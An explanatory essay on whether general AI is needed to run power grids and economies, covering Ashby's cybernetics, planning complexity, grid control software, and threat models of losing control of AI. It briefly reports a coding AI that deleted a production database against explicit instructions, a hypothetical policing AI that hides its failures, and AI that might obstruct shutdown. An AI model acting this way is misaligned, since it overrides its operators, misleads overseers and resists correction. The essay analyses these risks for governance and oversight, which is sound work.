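# Does running large-scale systems require general AI, and could such control be stopped?

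## The three questions and the terms they turn on

Modern societies depend on large-scale systems, which have many interacting parts and serve millions of people. Examples include power grids, financial markets, supply networks and national economies. Each has a controller, meaning whatever senses the system's state and chooses actions to keep it in the state someone wants. The controller may be a person, an organisation, a program or, usually, some mixture of these. As artificial intelligence (AI) takes over more of the sensing and choosing, writers on its future disagree about how far this will go, and whether AI could end up in charge of the world with nobody able to undo that.

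Their disagreement comes down to three questions. Does managing an economy, a power grid or global security require an AI with general abilities, or would many specialised programs be enough? Could people still direct or switch off an AI that managed such systems? And could AI improve too fast for anyone to intervene?

### A chain of claims

People often combine the answers into one argument: global control needs general AI, nobody can stop general AI once it exists, and fast progress will bring it before anyone can act. Parts of this argument have prominent defenders. Bess (2022), in *Controlling Things Versus Controlling Agents*, argues that people can easily control today's narrow machines, but that future general ones would behave as agents and be far harder to control. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, expects general AI to lead to superintelligence, AI that outperforms even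 the combined expertise of humanity, and thinks no human institution could reliably control it.

The worry about speed is usually based on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A "fast" takeoff lasts from weeks to a couple of years.

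Any one of these claims can be false while the others are true. If specialised programs could together run the ports, payment systems, power supply and police, global control could come before general AI and without it. General AI might still be unstoppable and arrive quickly. If general AI can be stopped, because it runs in a few data centres whose owners can cut the power, global control might still require it, and general AI might still arrive within months.

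Progress could also be slow. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) thought it plausible that progress would level off, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically between 2026 and 2030. Slow progress would give people more time to prepare, though they might not use it, and a general AI that took forty years to build could be just as hard to stop as one built sooner.

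The chain would also have a gap even if every claim in it were true, because needing general AI to run the world doesn't mean that general AI is enough to run it. A general AI could be indispensable and still do the job badly, or never get the chance. Aguirre accepts much of the chain but rejects its ending. He argues that governments can prevent superintelligence by capping the computing power that goes into AI, though he thinks nobody could control a superintelligence that already exists. So "nobody can stop it" could mean at least two things, that nobody can prevent superintelligence or that nobody can control it once it exists, and an argument can switch between them without anyone noticing.

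### A power grid as the example

A continental power grid is a useful test case for these claims because machines already do much of the controlling and people still do the rest. In continental Europe's grid, generators from Portugal to Poland run in step at fifty cycles a second. Supply has to match demand at every moment because the wires store almost no energy. When demand exceeds supply, the frequency falls. If it falls far enough, power stations disconnect to protect themselves, which worsens the shortage, and a blackout can spread across borders.

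The fastest control is automatic. Protective relays disconnect a faulty line in around a tenth of a second. Governors at power stations raise output within seconds of a drop in frequency, and central software then adjusts output over some minutes to return the frequency to 50 hertz. No one approves these actions individually, as they happen too fast for that.

Human operators work on a scale of minutes and hours. They watch the load on each line, call up reserves, decide when a line can come out of service for repair, and phone the operators of neighbouring grids when something looks wrong. Regulators, ministries and associations of grid companies sit above them and decide, over years, how much reserve to hold, how far the frequency may vary and whose supply to cut first in an emergency.

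A relay on the grid acts automatically, but an engineer chose its settings under rules that a regulator approved. People have kept human direction, which is the practical ability to set a system's goals, notice when it departs from them, and correct or stop it. They exercise most of it in the slow layers. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (Whittlestone and Clarke, 2022) reported early uses of AI in forecasting the next day's electricity demand. These forecasts inform an operator's decisions but don't replace any of them.

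### Specialised and general AI

Specialised (or narrow) AI is built or trained for one kind of task and cannot take on unfamiliar kinds. For example, a system that forecasts electricity demand cannot negotiate with a neighbouring grid company. General AI can learn and carry out most kinds of cognitive work about as well as a capable person, including kinds it was not built or trained for.

There is no sharp border between them. Aguirre separates three properties: autonomy (how far a system acts without human input), generality (how wide a range of tasks it covers) and intelligence (how well it does them). He holds that full artificial general intelligence, or AGI, requires all three at a high level, and suggests reading the initials as "autonomous general intelligence" instead. His standard is higher than the definition above because he requires the performance of top experts, while that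 definition requires only that of a capable person.

These properties vary separately. A top chess program can beat any human at chess but can do nothing else. The chatbots that Aguirre described in early 2025 covered a very wide range of subjects but mostly left users to act on the output. A protective relay on the grid is more autonomous than those chatbots, but it has no breadth and hardly any skill. Aguirre cautions that the AI types in his table are "points along continuous spectra rather than sharp divisions".

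Breadth can't be reduced to one number either. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its standard and divides that into ten abilities, each worth a tenth of the score. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) plots each AI system against a sample of people on ten faculties, so a system can beat the median person on nine and fall short on the tenth. Bengio and colleagues call such unevenness "jagged". In early 2026, they found that leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in a picture. A system with one serious weakness fails a strict test of generality, but it might still do nearly everything a grid control room requires if the work there doesn't require that ability.

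A definition based on human ability tests also leaves out autonomous action, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, though autonomous action matters a great deal for control. A system could count as general on such a test and never do anything until a person prompts it.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further and rejects humans as the standard for generality. It argues that human cognition is not truly general, and prefers to measure how fast a system adapts to new tasks. That seems a fair point about the word "general", but it matters less for questions about control. People currently do the parts of the job that machines do not, and an AI that takes over has to cover those parts, whatever the ability is called. Under the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby's principle of requisite variety, a controller needs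 at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances it must cancel, so the breadth it needs depends on the system it controls.

### Running a system and seizing one

An AI can come to run a system because the owners hand over the job, or because it takes the job from people who want to keep it. These call for quite different abilities. If Europe's grid companies gave an AI their control rooms, it would receive the measurements, the passwords, the legal authority and the help of the engineers. It would only have to be good at running a grid. An AI that seized the grid would have to break into many separate companies and hold off staff who can drive to a substation and work the switches by hand. It would also have governments to deal with. Then it would have to run the grid, at least well enough to power its own computers. (Wrecking is easier than either. An attacker can black out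 a region with no idea how to keep it lit.)

Seizing control of the whole world would take a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. Running things requires customers but no such lead. Aguirre imagines a chief executive whose rivals all use AI aides. The executive's own aide gives good advice so reliably that the executive's job eventually shrinks to clicking "yes, go ahead".

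Whittlestone and Clarke's account of how people might lose control of an AI-run economy also involves no seizure of control. It assumes that AI becomes capable enough to make automating most of the economy's tasks desirable, and that people, however hard they try, may understand the systems too poorly to tell whether the systems really pursue their operators' aims. Neither assumption requires a hostile act. They suggest that a gradual loss of control, which people notice only once society relies almost entirely on AI, may be more plausible than the better-known story of a single system that suddenly shoots ahead.

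That condition is dependence, which means that switching a system off would do more harm than its users will accept. Aguirre expects people to end up no more able to turn off the AI systems running things than they can now turn off oil companies or the internet. Every oil pump has an off switch, but shutting them all down would disrupt everyone's lives by the next day.

Some researchers use "passive loss of control" for cases where people hand control to AI systems, and "active loss of control" for cases where AI systems work around or oppose human oversight. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 experimental studies bearing on active loss and graded the evidence "weakly plausible". The grade reflects the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. The systems in those studies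 date from mid-2025 or earlier. The review doesn't cover passive loss, so its grade doesn't apply to a power grid whose owners handed control of it to an AI system.

### What "stop" can mean

If a program running in one control room tells power stations how much to generate, an operator can halt that running program and fall back on a spare machine or the telephone. Stopping every copy takes more work, because someone has to find the program in all the other control rooms that use it, in the vendor's backups and on any computer to which a thief has moved it. If a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained neural network, nobody has a list of the copies. Stopping further development means preventing everyone who knows how to build the next version from doing so, which takes laws, inspections and probably treaties.

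Doing one of these jobs does not accomplish the others. Halting the program leaves the file in place, and even if every file is erased, the engineers can train another model. A ban on all further training would not stop the systems already running.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, includes part of this in an emergency plan. Containment cuts an AI off from what it needs to operate, such as data centres, networks and electric power. The AI may survive containment, so responders have to neutralise it before they lift the containment, because dormant copies on scattered devices could start up again. At the most severe level, containment includes shutting down power infrastructure. For an AI that runs the grid, that would mean turning off the grid, and Gruetzemacher warns that losing power infrastructure could directly affect life support equipment for billions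 of people.

A kill switch is any prepared technical or legal means of stopping an AI system quickly. Someone who proposes one should say what job it is meant to do. It also helps if the AI is corrigible, meaning that its operators can correct it or switch it off without its trying to prevent or provoke this. Corrigibility removes one obstacle to switching the AI off but does not reduce dependence on it.

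### Who has lost control

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 edition of the international safety report used a narrower definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear path to regaining it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a coding AI that wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The incident meets the Code's definition but not the report's, because the people in charge easily regained control.

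Stix and colleagues also noticed that the report's wording left it unclear whether a case would count as loss of control if recovery was possible but ruinous. The 2026 wording, which Gruetzemacher quotes, includes such cases because regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible".

The Code's definition is close to the loss of human direction, but it leaves out whether people notice the loss. Whittlestone and Clarke give an example where this matters, in which a police force adopts AI to make communities safer. The AI raises the reported sense of safety by driving down complaints and hiding its failures. The force could shut it down at any time but sees no reason to.

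One operator can lose control of a system without everyone losing it. If a national grid company lost control of its software, neighbouring companies could disconnect it by opening the lines at the border. If a thief took over the software, the thief would have control even though the company didn't. An AI might also obey a single owner perfectly and leave everyone else with no say, which is why *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) lists concentrated power separately from AI that acts against human interests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) allows for the possibility that people deliberately release a highly autonomous system, so everyone could lose control without an AI first breaking free.

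Early work on AI safety mostly treated loss of control as a threshold that a system either crosses or does not. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) contrasts this with a newer account in which people lose control gradually, through drift and dependency, as they drop out of the systems that govern collective life. In that case, every operator might still have a working switch but be unable to use it first without unacceptable losses.

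There is therefore a tradeoff between how broad a controller's abilities are and how easily it can be stopped. A controller narrow enough to switch off easily may fail when something happens, on the grid or beyond it, that its builders never foresaw. If it is broad enough to cope with such events, it may also be able to foresee being switched off and obstruct it. It is unclear whether using many narrow controllers would avoid this problem or only spread the dependence across more systems, each with its own off switch.

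## What regulating a large system demands of its controller

The principle of requisite variety rests on a counting argument that Ashby set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). The simplest version requires only division.

### Counting disturbances and responses

Ashby starts with a two-player game. The first player represents the disturbances and picks a row of the table below. The second player, the controller, sees the row and then picks a column. The letter in the chosen cell is the outcome, and the controller wants it to be *a*.

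| Disturbance | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

The controller can always win here by answering row 1 with β, row 2 with α and row 3 with γ. Without column γ, it would lose whenever row 3 came up.

No letter occurs twice in any column, so the controller can't get the same outcome from two different disturbances by repeating one response. In any such table, it needs a different column for each row to keep the outcome the same. With *r* rows and *c* columns, it can get the same outcome for at most *c* rows, so at least *r*/*c* different outcomes must occur over the full set of disturbances.

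Suppose that 64 kinds of disturbance can hit a regional power grid and that its controller has 8 responses. The controller can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below 64/8 = 8, and at most 8 of the 64 disturbances can lead to the outcome the operators want. With 16 responses, the minimum falls to 4 outcomes. The controller would need at least 64 responses to hold the outcome constant.

Ashby calls these numbers varieties and usually takes their logarithms, which turns the division into a subtraction. In bits (logarithms to base 2), the disturbances have a variety of 6 and the responses a variety of 3, so the outcomes have a variety of at least 3, which is 8 kinds again. In general,

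$V_O \geq V_D - V_R$

where the letters stand for outcome, disturbance and response. This is the law of requisite variety. It depends on how one can arrange letters in a table and owes nothing to experiment, so no invention can get round it.

Counting treats a once-a-century storm and a daily dip in demand alike. Ashby's second version uses entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty, which takes account of how often each thing happens:

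$H(E) \geq H(D) + H_D(R) - H(R)$

*H*(*D*), *H*(*R*) and *H*(*E*) are the entropies of the disturbance, the response and the outcome. $H_D(R)$ is the uncertainty about the response once the disturbance is known. It is zero for a controller that always responds to a given disturbance in the same way, so for such a controller *H*(*E*) ≥ *H*(*D*) − *H*(*R*). A controller that chooses partly at random wastes some of its variety.

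If all 64 disturbances are equally likely, *H*(*D*) is 6 bits, as before. If one of them accounts for half of all cases and the other 63 share the rest equally, *H*(*D*) drops to about 4 bits. With 8 responses, at least about 1 bit of uncertainty then remains, as much as in a coin toss.

### What the count leaves out

Some disturbances need no response because the system absorbs them, as a tortoise's shell absorbs most knocks and a power station's heavy rotors absorb small jolts. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* accounts for this buffering by subtracting a constant *K*, also in bits, from the right-hand side. If buffering lets one response cope with four disturbances at a time, *K* is 2 and the minimum in the grid example falls from 8 outcomes to 2.

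Ashby's law also ignores the size of each disturbance. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) compares small disturbances to raindrops on a hard surface, which cause only small fluctuations. A system has to respond to the large ones or perish. A controller that deals only with large changes may therefore manage with a coarse description of its surroundings. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2022), in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity*, extended the law to require enough variety at each scale separately. A million home thermostats have a huge number of joint settings, but they can't make up for the loss of a power station unless something makes them act together.

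They also stress that the law's condition is necessary but not sufficient. A controller might have 64 responses and still choose the wrong one, or choose too late.

The controller also needs to find out what has happened. Ashby showed that a controller's capacity to regulate can't exceed its capacity as a communication channel. In one of his exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His ten signallers each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at 2 bits a letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 per cent of the 10 million he would need for complete regulation.

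Ashby applied the law to dictators. He wrote that Hitler's control over Germany, commonly described as total, amounted to "just 1 man-power", though he admitted that this remained to be tested. The claim seems too strict if a dictator's officials count as part of the controller, since each of them adds possible responses. It's more convincing as a limit on how much one person can decide personally, and machines that carry out orders perfectly wouldn't raise that limit.

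Many controllers get information about a disturbance only from the error it causes. The thermostat in a water bath can't detect a cold flask before someone puts it in, so it reacts only once the water has begun to cool. Ashby proved that such a controller can never be perfect, because the steadier it keeps the temperature, the less information it gets about disturbances. In practice small errors are often harmless, and they give the controller the information it needs to prevent large ones.

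### Why size alone is not the obstacle

Ashby thought large systems were hard to regulate because of the variety of their disturbances, though people blamed their size. More parts usually mean more ways for things to go wrong, but not always, because many disturbances occur together or repeat. Ashby calls any such regularity a constraint. When a controller's capacity can't be increased and its owners won't lower their standards, it can succeed only by finding a constraint.

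Repetition among disturbances helps a controller most. Ashby imagines a heated water bath that only three things can disturb: a draught, sunshine or a cold object. Over a year it might meet 400 of these disturbances, which could come in 3 to the power of 400 possible sequences, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A machine with three rules can handle any of these sequences because the disturbances come one at a time, so whoever is responsible for the bath can build the machine once and leave it to run.

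This is a strong argument for specialised controllers. A narrow program can run even an enormous system whose history never repeats, if that history consists of the same few kinds of event.

### Splitting a system among local controllers

Suppose the grid region consists of two halves that don't affect each other. Eight kinds of thing can happen in each half, counting "nothing" as one, so the region as a whole still faces 8 × 8 = 64 combinations. A single controller would need 64 responses, but two small controllers with 8 responses each can do the same job, since each deals only with its own half.

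The two small controllers are no exception to the law, because together they still have 64 joint responses. But they need only 16 rules between them, whereas the single controller needs 64. With ten independent parts, local controllers need 80 rules in total, while a single list covering every combination would have more than a billion.

Now suppose that disturbances in the right half also affect the left, and that the disturbances in each half are numbered from 0 to 7. The left half needs the response whose number is the sum of the two disturbances, starting again at 0 after 7. The left controller detects only the disturbance in its own half. It can cancel that one, but the effect of the other remains and can take any of 8 values. The left half therefore has as many possible outcomes as if its controller had done nothing.

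The left controller has enough responses and lacks only information. A 1-bit message about whether the disturbance on the right is in the lower four or the upper four reduces the outcomes from 8 to 4. Three bits reduce them to one. If only the worst disturbance on the right spills over, and always in the same way, a simple alarm is enough. Ashby thought most natural systems were loosely coupled in this way. Cattle in a herd, for example, affect one another much less than the limbs of a single animal do.

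Coupling also makes it harder to work out good rules in advance. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) shows that when two or more controllers share one goal but each sees only part of the system, finding the best joint plan over a limited number of steps is "NEXP-complete". This means no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. According to *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014), solving it in practice may take double exponential time, which grows like 2 to the power of 2<sup>*n*</sup>. At *n* = 5 that is about 4 billion steps, and at *n* = 6 about 18 billion billion.

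Letting the controllers communicate doesn't necessarily make planning easier. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that communication did not change the worst-case difficulty of any class of problem they studied, although some of those classes were easy to begin with. These results concern finding the best possible plan in the worst case. Grid operators only need a plan that works, and engineers can design simple connections between regions.

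### Does a good controller need a model of everything?

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published the paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Taken literally, the title would mean a controller for the whole world needs a model of the whole world, which sounds a lot like general intelligence.

They proved something narrower. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states the theorem as follows: among all the regulators that make the outcome as predictable as possible, the simplest ones must be a "homomorphic image" of the system. Roughly, this means that such a regulator always gives the same response to the same state of the system, so its responses form a simplified map of those states. The list of eight rules for half a grid would meet this condition.

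Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the proof covers only good regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". A controller might have two responses to a storm that both keep the lights on, and toss a coin to choose between them. It would regulate perfectly, but its behaviour would not be a map of the system.

The proof also assumes that the regulator knows the state of the system exactly. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) describes the proof's premises as highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings. Despite these objections, *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) still presents the slogan as the content of the theorem, though its own example, a thermostat that contains a model of room temperature, shows that "model" may mean very little.

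Virgo and colleagues offer a replacement theorem with weaker assumptions. They count a controller as good if, from at least some starting conditions, it and its surroundings will stay within acceptable limits forever, such as a room staying between 19 and 25 degrees. They prove that an outside observer can always interpret such a controller as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them. These beliefs depend partly on how the observer describes the machine, and they may be trivial. So neither theorem sets a minimum for how much a controller has to understand.

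### The economy as the hardest test

Economists have argued for a century about whether anyone could run a national economy from one place. Ludwig von Mises started the debate in 1920. He argued that if the state owns all the factories and machines, nobody trades them, so they have no market prices, and planners can't tell which of two ways of making something wastes less. Friedrich Hayek added in 1945 that no one person ever has all the necessary knowledge, which is scattered among millions of people and often concerns local and passing circumstances. Oskar Lange replied in a 1967 essay that a computer could solve the planners' equations faster than a market could. Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell argued in more detail in 1993 that ordinary computers could handle the calculations.

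People often conflate two recurring objections in this debate, as the advocacy site C4SS notes. One is that planners can't get the facts, and the other is that they couldn't do the calculations even if they had the facts. Linear programming, which the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed in 1939 while working on a problem for the plywood industry, makes it possible to separate these objections. A linear programme consists of quantities to choose, limits on them, and a weighted total to maximise. For an economy, the quantities are how much of each good to produce, the limits come from the available labour, materials and machines, and the weights express how much each good is worth.

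The statistician Cosma Shalizi estimated the size of the sums in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012). For *n* quantities, *m* limits and a permitted error of ε, the best guarantee he knew of was a number of steps proportional to

$(m+n)^{3/2} \, n^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$

If *m* grows in proportion to *n*, the first factor grows as *n*<sup>1.5</sup> and the whole expression as *n*<sup>3.5</sup>. Tightening the permitted error from one part in a hundred to one in ten thousand only doubles the work, so accepting a less accurate plan saves little.

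The Soviet Union of 1983 had about 12 million distinct products, according to the economist Alec Nove. Shalizi generously assumes that a computer can solve a problem of that size in one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so a plan has to treat coats in the two cities as different goods. With a thousand places, the plan has 12 billion quantities, and the work grows by a factor of 1,000<sup>3.5</sup>, or about 32 billion. Solving it would then take 32 billion seconds, which is roughly a thousand years, so his arithmetic is right.

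Most of that time comes from the connections between places. If each of the thousand places could plan alone, the job would take a thousand seconds on the same computer, or about 17 minutes. Shalizi rejects this approach because every industry draws on the same limited supply of labour and a change in one affects the rest. If planners ignored the connections and let each computer handle its own part, he observes, each computer would behave much like a firm, and the resulting mismatches would resemble the anarchy of the market.

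The thousand-year estimate is still uncertain. The formula guarantees that a solver will finish any problem of that size within a certain time, but it doesn't rule out a faster method or some structure in real economies that makes them easier to plan. The estimate is also very sensitive to the exponent. If the work grew as *n*<sup>2.5</sup>, the same plan would take one year. A computer a thousand times faster would also cut the time to one year. In 2012, Shalizi knew of no reason to expect a lower exponent. His estimate is good evidence that the work grows much faster than the economy, but it doesn't show that planning will always be impractical.

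Some errors go the other way. The formula assumes that making twice as much takes twice the inputs, but real production often has fixed costs. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk burns most of its fuel even if the plane is nearly empty. No general-purpose algorithm handles such costs well, and they also undermine the theorems economists use to argue that markets are efficient.

Setting only prices and letting people trade at them doesn't help the planners either, because computing the best prices is, as far as Shalizi could find, as hard as computing the best plan. He cites work by Robert Axtell in which pairs of traders get close to a consistent set of prices in a time proportional to *n*<sup>2</sup>, much faster than any central method he knew of. But the outcome depends on who happened to trade with whom, so this method gives planners less control over it.

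### Adding up a plan and choosing one

Cockshott's optimism is based on an easier problem. In a 1990 paper he started from a list of everything the economy should produce and calculated the inputs this would require. Most goods use only a small number of others directly. If there are *n* goods and each uses *k* others on average, the number of steps needed to get within an error of ε is proportional to *kn* log(1/ε). For 12 billion goods, 100 direct inputs each and an error of one in a thousand, this is about 8 trillion steps, which takes seconds on a machine that does a trillion a second.

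Shalizi (2012), in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, accepts this sum but denies that it answers the question. The hard part is deciding how much of everything to make and choosing a single way of making each thing, and the method requires someone to have done this already. If one method of making steel uses more coal and another uses more labour, the better choice depends on how scarce coal and labour are everywhere else. Adding up the inputs is one step that planners would have to repeat many times to reach a plan.

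He still concludes that planning works when the data are good, the goal is clear and the problem is small enough, and computers can handle larger problems as they improve. Large firms plan internally all the time. A central bank steers an economy by setting a few prices and leaving the rest alone, which takes far less computation than a complete plan. Anyone who claims that AI could or couldn't control the world economy needs to say which of these kinds of control they mean.

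### Choosing what to maximise

Every linear programme starts with weights that mathematics can't supply. Kantorovich instead fixed the proportions of goods, such as three nappies to every towel, and maximised the total, but somebody still has to choose those proportions.

A dictator who set one weight a second without sleeping would need about 380 years to get through 12 billion goods, which illustrates Ashby's point about one man-power. Shalizi argues that voters would do no better. They could choose between summaries of plans, but officials would have to fill in the details, which also favour some people over others.

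People also turn out to be wrong about what they want, so a planner needs a way to discover these mistakes and correct the plan. Markets do this through what sells and what doesn't, but they respond only to the wishes of people with money to spend. Shalizi regards that as also a choice of values, and an unattractive one.

### What modern AI would change

Better AI could relieve some of these difficulties, including the poor state of the data. *Optimizing things in the USSR* (2016) quotes a researcher from a 1973 book on Soviet planning who complained that he spent 90 per cent of his time cleaning data and 10 per cent on modelling. A language model that can read invoices and match product descriptions might well reverse those proportions. AI might also find shortcuts in the structure of a real economy that Shalizi had no reason to expect.

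AI would help less with dishonesty. Soviet managers lied to the planners about their factories' resources and capacity, and Shalizi knew of no good mathematical remedy. An AI could check a manager's claims against the factory's electricity use or satellite pictures of its yard, but the managers would have AI as well.

Hayek's objection is the hardest to assess. Some of the knowledge he had in mind is already in people's heads, and they might tell a machine if asked, but some of it doesn't exist until people have to choose. A shopkeeper may not know how much she would pay for faster delivery until someone offers it to her. An AI could make the offer, but it would then be using something like a market to find out.

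None of this obviously requires general AI. Specialised programs could clean data, forecast demand and solve very large optimisation problems, though they would have to be much better than the ones Shalizi had in mind.

### The argument that complexity calls for general AI

In *The Human Governance Problem*, Atreides (2023) argues that governments need general AI to run large-scale systems, first as an adviser that leaves the decisions to people. He thinks the systems people have built already exceed human "cognitive bandwidth", the amount of information people can take in and reason about. The United States tariff schedule, for example, runs to 4,334 pages. Even a moderately sized city is too complicated for human teams to manage well, he claims, and people who can't keep up fall back on mental shortcuts and biases. Adding specialists doesn't solve this, because each covers a narrower field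 and problems grow in the gaps between fields. In his view, narrow AI won't solve it either, because it works by probability and doesn't understand anything.

The premise that humans have limited bandwidth seems right and agrees with Ashby. But narrow machines can provide plenty of bandwidth. A program can search 4,334 pages of tariffs without being able to do anything else. Atreides also sets a very high bar for general AI by including consciousness, emotional experience and free will in his definition. The law of requisite variety doesn't require a controller to have any of these. He also has an interest in the conclusion, because his own laboratory is preparing such systems.

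One of his examples even supports the opposite conclusion. The states of the American South-West have allocated more water from the Colorado River than flows through it, which is easy to see by comparing the total allocation with the flow. Fixing this means giving farmers and cities less water, which is difficult for reasons that have little to do with complexity.

An essay from the Internet Governance Project explains why more capable machines may not help with such cases. It distinguishes control over a single machine or organism, control that arises when many people adjust to one another through prices, laws and institutions, and public policy, which intervenes from above to change the results. Algorithms can increase the scale of the first two but have only a weak effect on policy, because policymakers still have imperfect knowledge and interests of their own, and still need others to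 agree. The essay's claim that machines will only ever pursue goals that people give them is too strong, but its point about agreement doesn't depend on that claim.

Atreides's better argument is that some problems fall outside every narrow system's task, so none of the systems is set up to detect them. This gets worse as the number of narrow systems grows.

### Events that nobody listed

Ashby's table has a row for every disturbance. He assumes throughout that someone has already drawn up the table and decided which outcomes are acceptable. A specialised controller is in effect a completed table, which can be as long as the computer's memory allows.

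Suppose that a software update makes a million electric cars start charging in the same second. If no engineer thought of this, the grid's controllers have no rule for it. They may still cope, because to them it looks like any other sudden rise in demand. If it recurs every night at a different time, they will keep treating the symptom. Somebody has to guess that the cars are responsible, find out who wrote the update and persuade that company to withdraw it. That takes reasoning about software, commerce and people, none of which was in the table, and it is the kind of work that calls for general ability. (Eric Drexler's proposal for AI services would meet such needs by developing new specialised systems as they arise, which moves the generality into the process that develops them.)

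Disputes about goals also call for general ability, though it won't settle them. When there isn't enough electricity, someone has to decide whether a hospital, an aluminium smelter or a suburb loses power first. A capable AI could explain the consequences of each choice, draft a compromise and negotiate with all three. But if the parties want different things, it couldn't calculate the right answer, and it would have no authority to impose one unless people gave it that authority or it took it.

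A large system needs a great deal of information and computation because of its size, but it needs general ability only to the extent that new kinds of events occur or people disagree about the system's purpose. That ability doesn't have to be in the controller. Rivelli (2025), in *A Soft Landing into the Singularity*, proposes that general AI should design the algorithms for critical systems but never run the systems itself. The designs would follow fixed rules so that people could test them, and people would decide whether to use them. He worries that a language model in direct control would be "whimsical", because its answers are partly random and it may do something strange in an unfamiliar situation.

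His scheme resembles Ashby's water bath, where someone builds the machine and leaves it to run. It has the same weakness: fixed rules cover only what the designer foresaw. When something new happens, the old rules have to suffice until the designer has written new ones and people have tested and approved them. On a power grid, where a fault can spread in seconds, that could be far too slow, though operators can often shut down part of the grid safely and wait. In an economy, there are usually months to make the change. During an attack by an intelligent opponent, there may be no time at all, since the opponent can look for gaps in the current rules and change tactics as soon as new ones arrive. The case for putting general AI in direct control is therefore strongest in security, where people would also have the most trouble switching it off.

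## What automated systems run today

Specialised software already handles most of the routine work of running some very large systems. This works partly because engineers have found measurements that reduce a complicated event to a single number, so a program can respond correctly without working out what happened.

### Keeping a power grid in balance

The central software that returns Europe's grid to 50 hertz calculates one such number for each control area, which is usually a country. Engineers call it the area control error:

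$ACE = \Delta P + K \, \Delta f$

Here Δ*P* is the area's net electricity exports minus the agreed amount, Δ*f* is the frequency minus 50 hertz, and *K* measures how strongly the area's power stations react to a change in frequency. If the error is negative, the software signals those power stations to increase their output by the size of the error.

In a made-up example, a Spanish power station producing 500 megawatts fails and the frequency falls by 0.02 hertz across the continent. France's *K* is 5,000 megawatts per hertz, so the governors at French power stations add 100 megawatts, which flows abroad. France's error is 100 − 5,000 × 0.02 = 0, so its software makes no further change. Spain's *K* is 2,000, so Spanish stations add 40 megawatts and other countries supply the remaining 460. Spain's error is −460 − 2,000 × 0.02 = −500, which matches the power it lost. Spain can replace that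 power within minutes, even if nobody has yet identified the failed station.

The frequency gives each area's software the message it needs about the rest of the grid, because it is practically the same everywhere.

Another layer of software, called dispatch, calculates which power stations should run and at what output. It solves an optimisation problem much like Kantorovich's, minimising cost within the limits of the power lines, and many grid companies rerun it every five minutes. Operators handle whatever the program has no data on, such as a flood at a substation or a repair crew that needs a line switched off early.

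### Controllers that learn

Since 2019, the French grid company RTE and its partners have run competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) to see whether programs could learn some of the work of grid operators. Each program controls a simulated grid in five-minute steps. It can change the output of power stations or switch connections inside a substation to reroute electricity. A line that stays overloaded disconnects and its load shifts to other lines, so a few bad choices can cause a blackout, which ends the run.

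The first competition lasted six weeks and ended with ten secret test scenarios. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) reports that the seven best entries all beat the organisers' simple baselines. The most successful used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The organisers then made the grids larger. The table draws on *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022), *Think Twice, Act Once* (2025) and *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026).

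| Competition | Power lines | Generators | Winning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 20 | 5 | Reinforcement learning that began by imitating examples |
| 2020 (robustness track) | 59 | 22 | Evolution strategies, which try many variations of a controller and build on the best |
| 2022 | 186 | 62 | Tree search in the style of AlphaZero, a program for chess and Go |

The 2020 round added an opponent that kept disconnecting heavily loaded lines during 24 simulated weeks. Teams from the technology companies Baidu and Huawei took the top two places despite having little experience with electricity, according to *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021). That suggests a program can learn this work from a simulator with little built-in expert knowledge. The 2022 grid offered more than 70,000 possible switching actions, far more than an operator could compare in five minutes.

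These controllers are very narrow. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) tested a new method against a controller adapted from the winner of a 2023 competition round, and described the older controller as highly specialised and tailored to one grid's set of actions. Research has also stayed in simulation. In August 2026, *Learning to Run Power Networks* returned to the first competition's grid, which has 14 substations compared with thousands in Europe's real grid, and *Think Twice, Act Once* used the competition's simulated grids to test a language model paired with reinforcement learning.

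A 2021 round dealt directly with handing work back to people. Programs could raise an alarm when they predicted a failure, but each alarm used up part of a limited budget of the operator's attention. A program that raised alarms constantly would therefore run out before it needed them.

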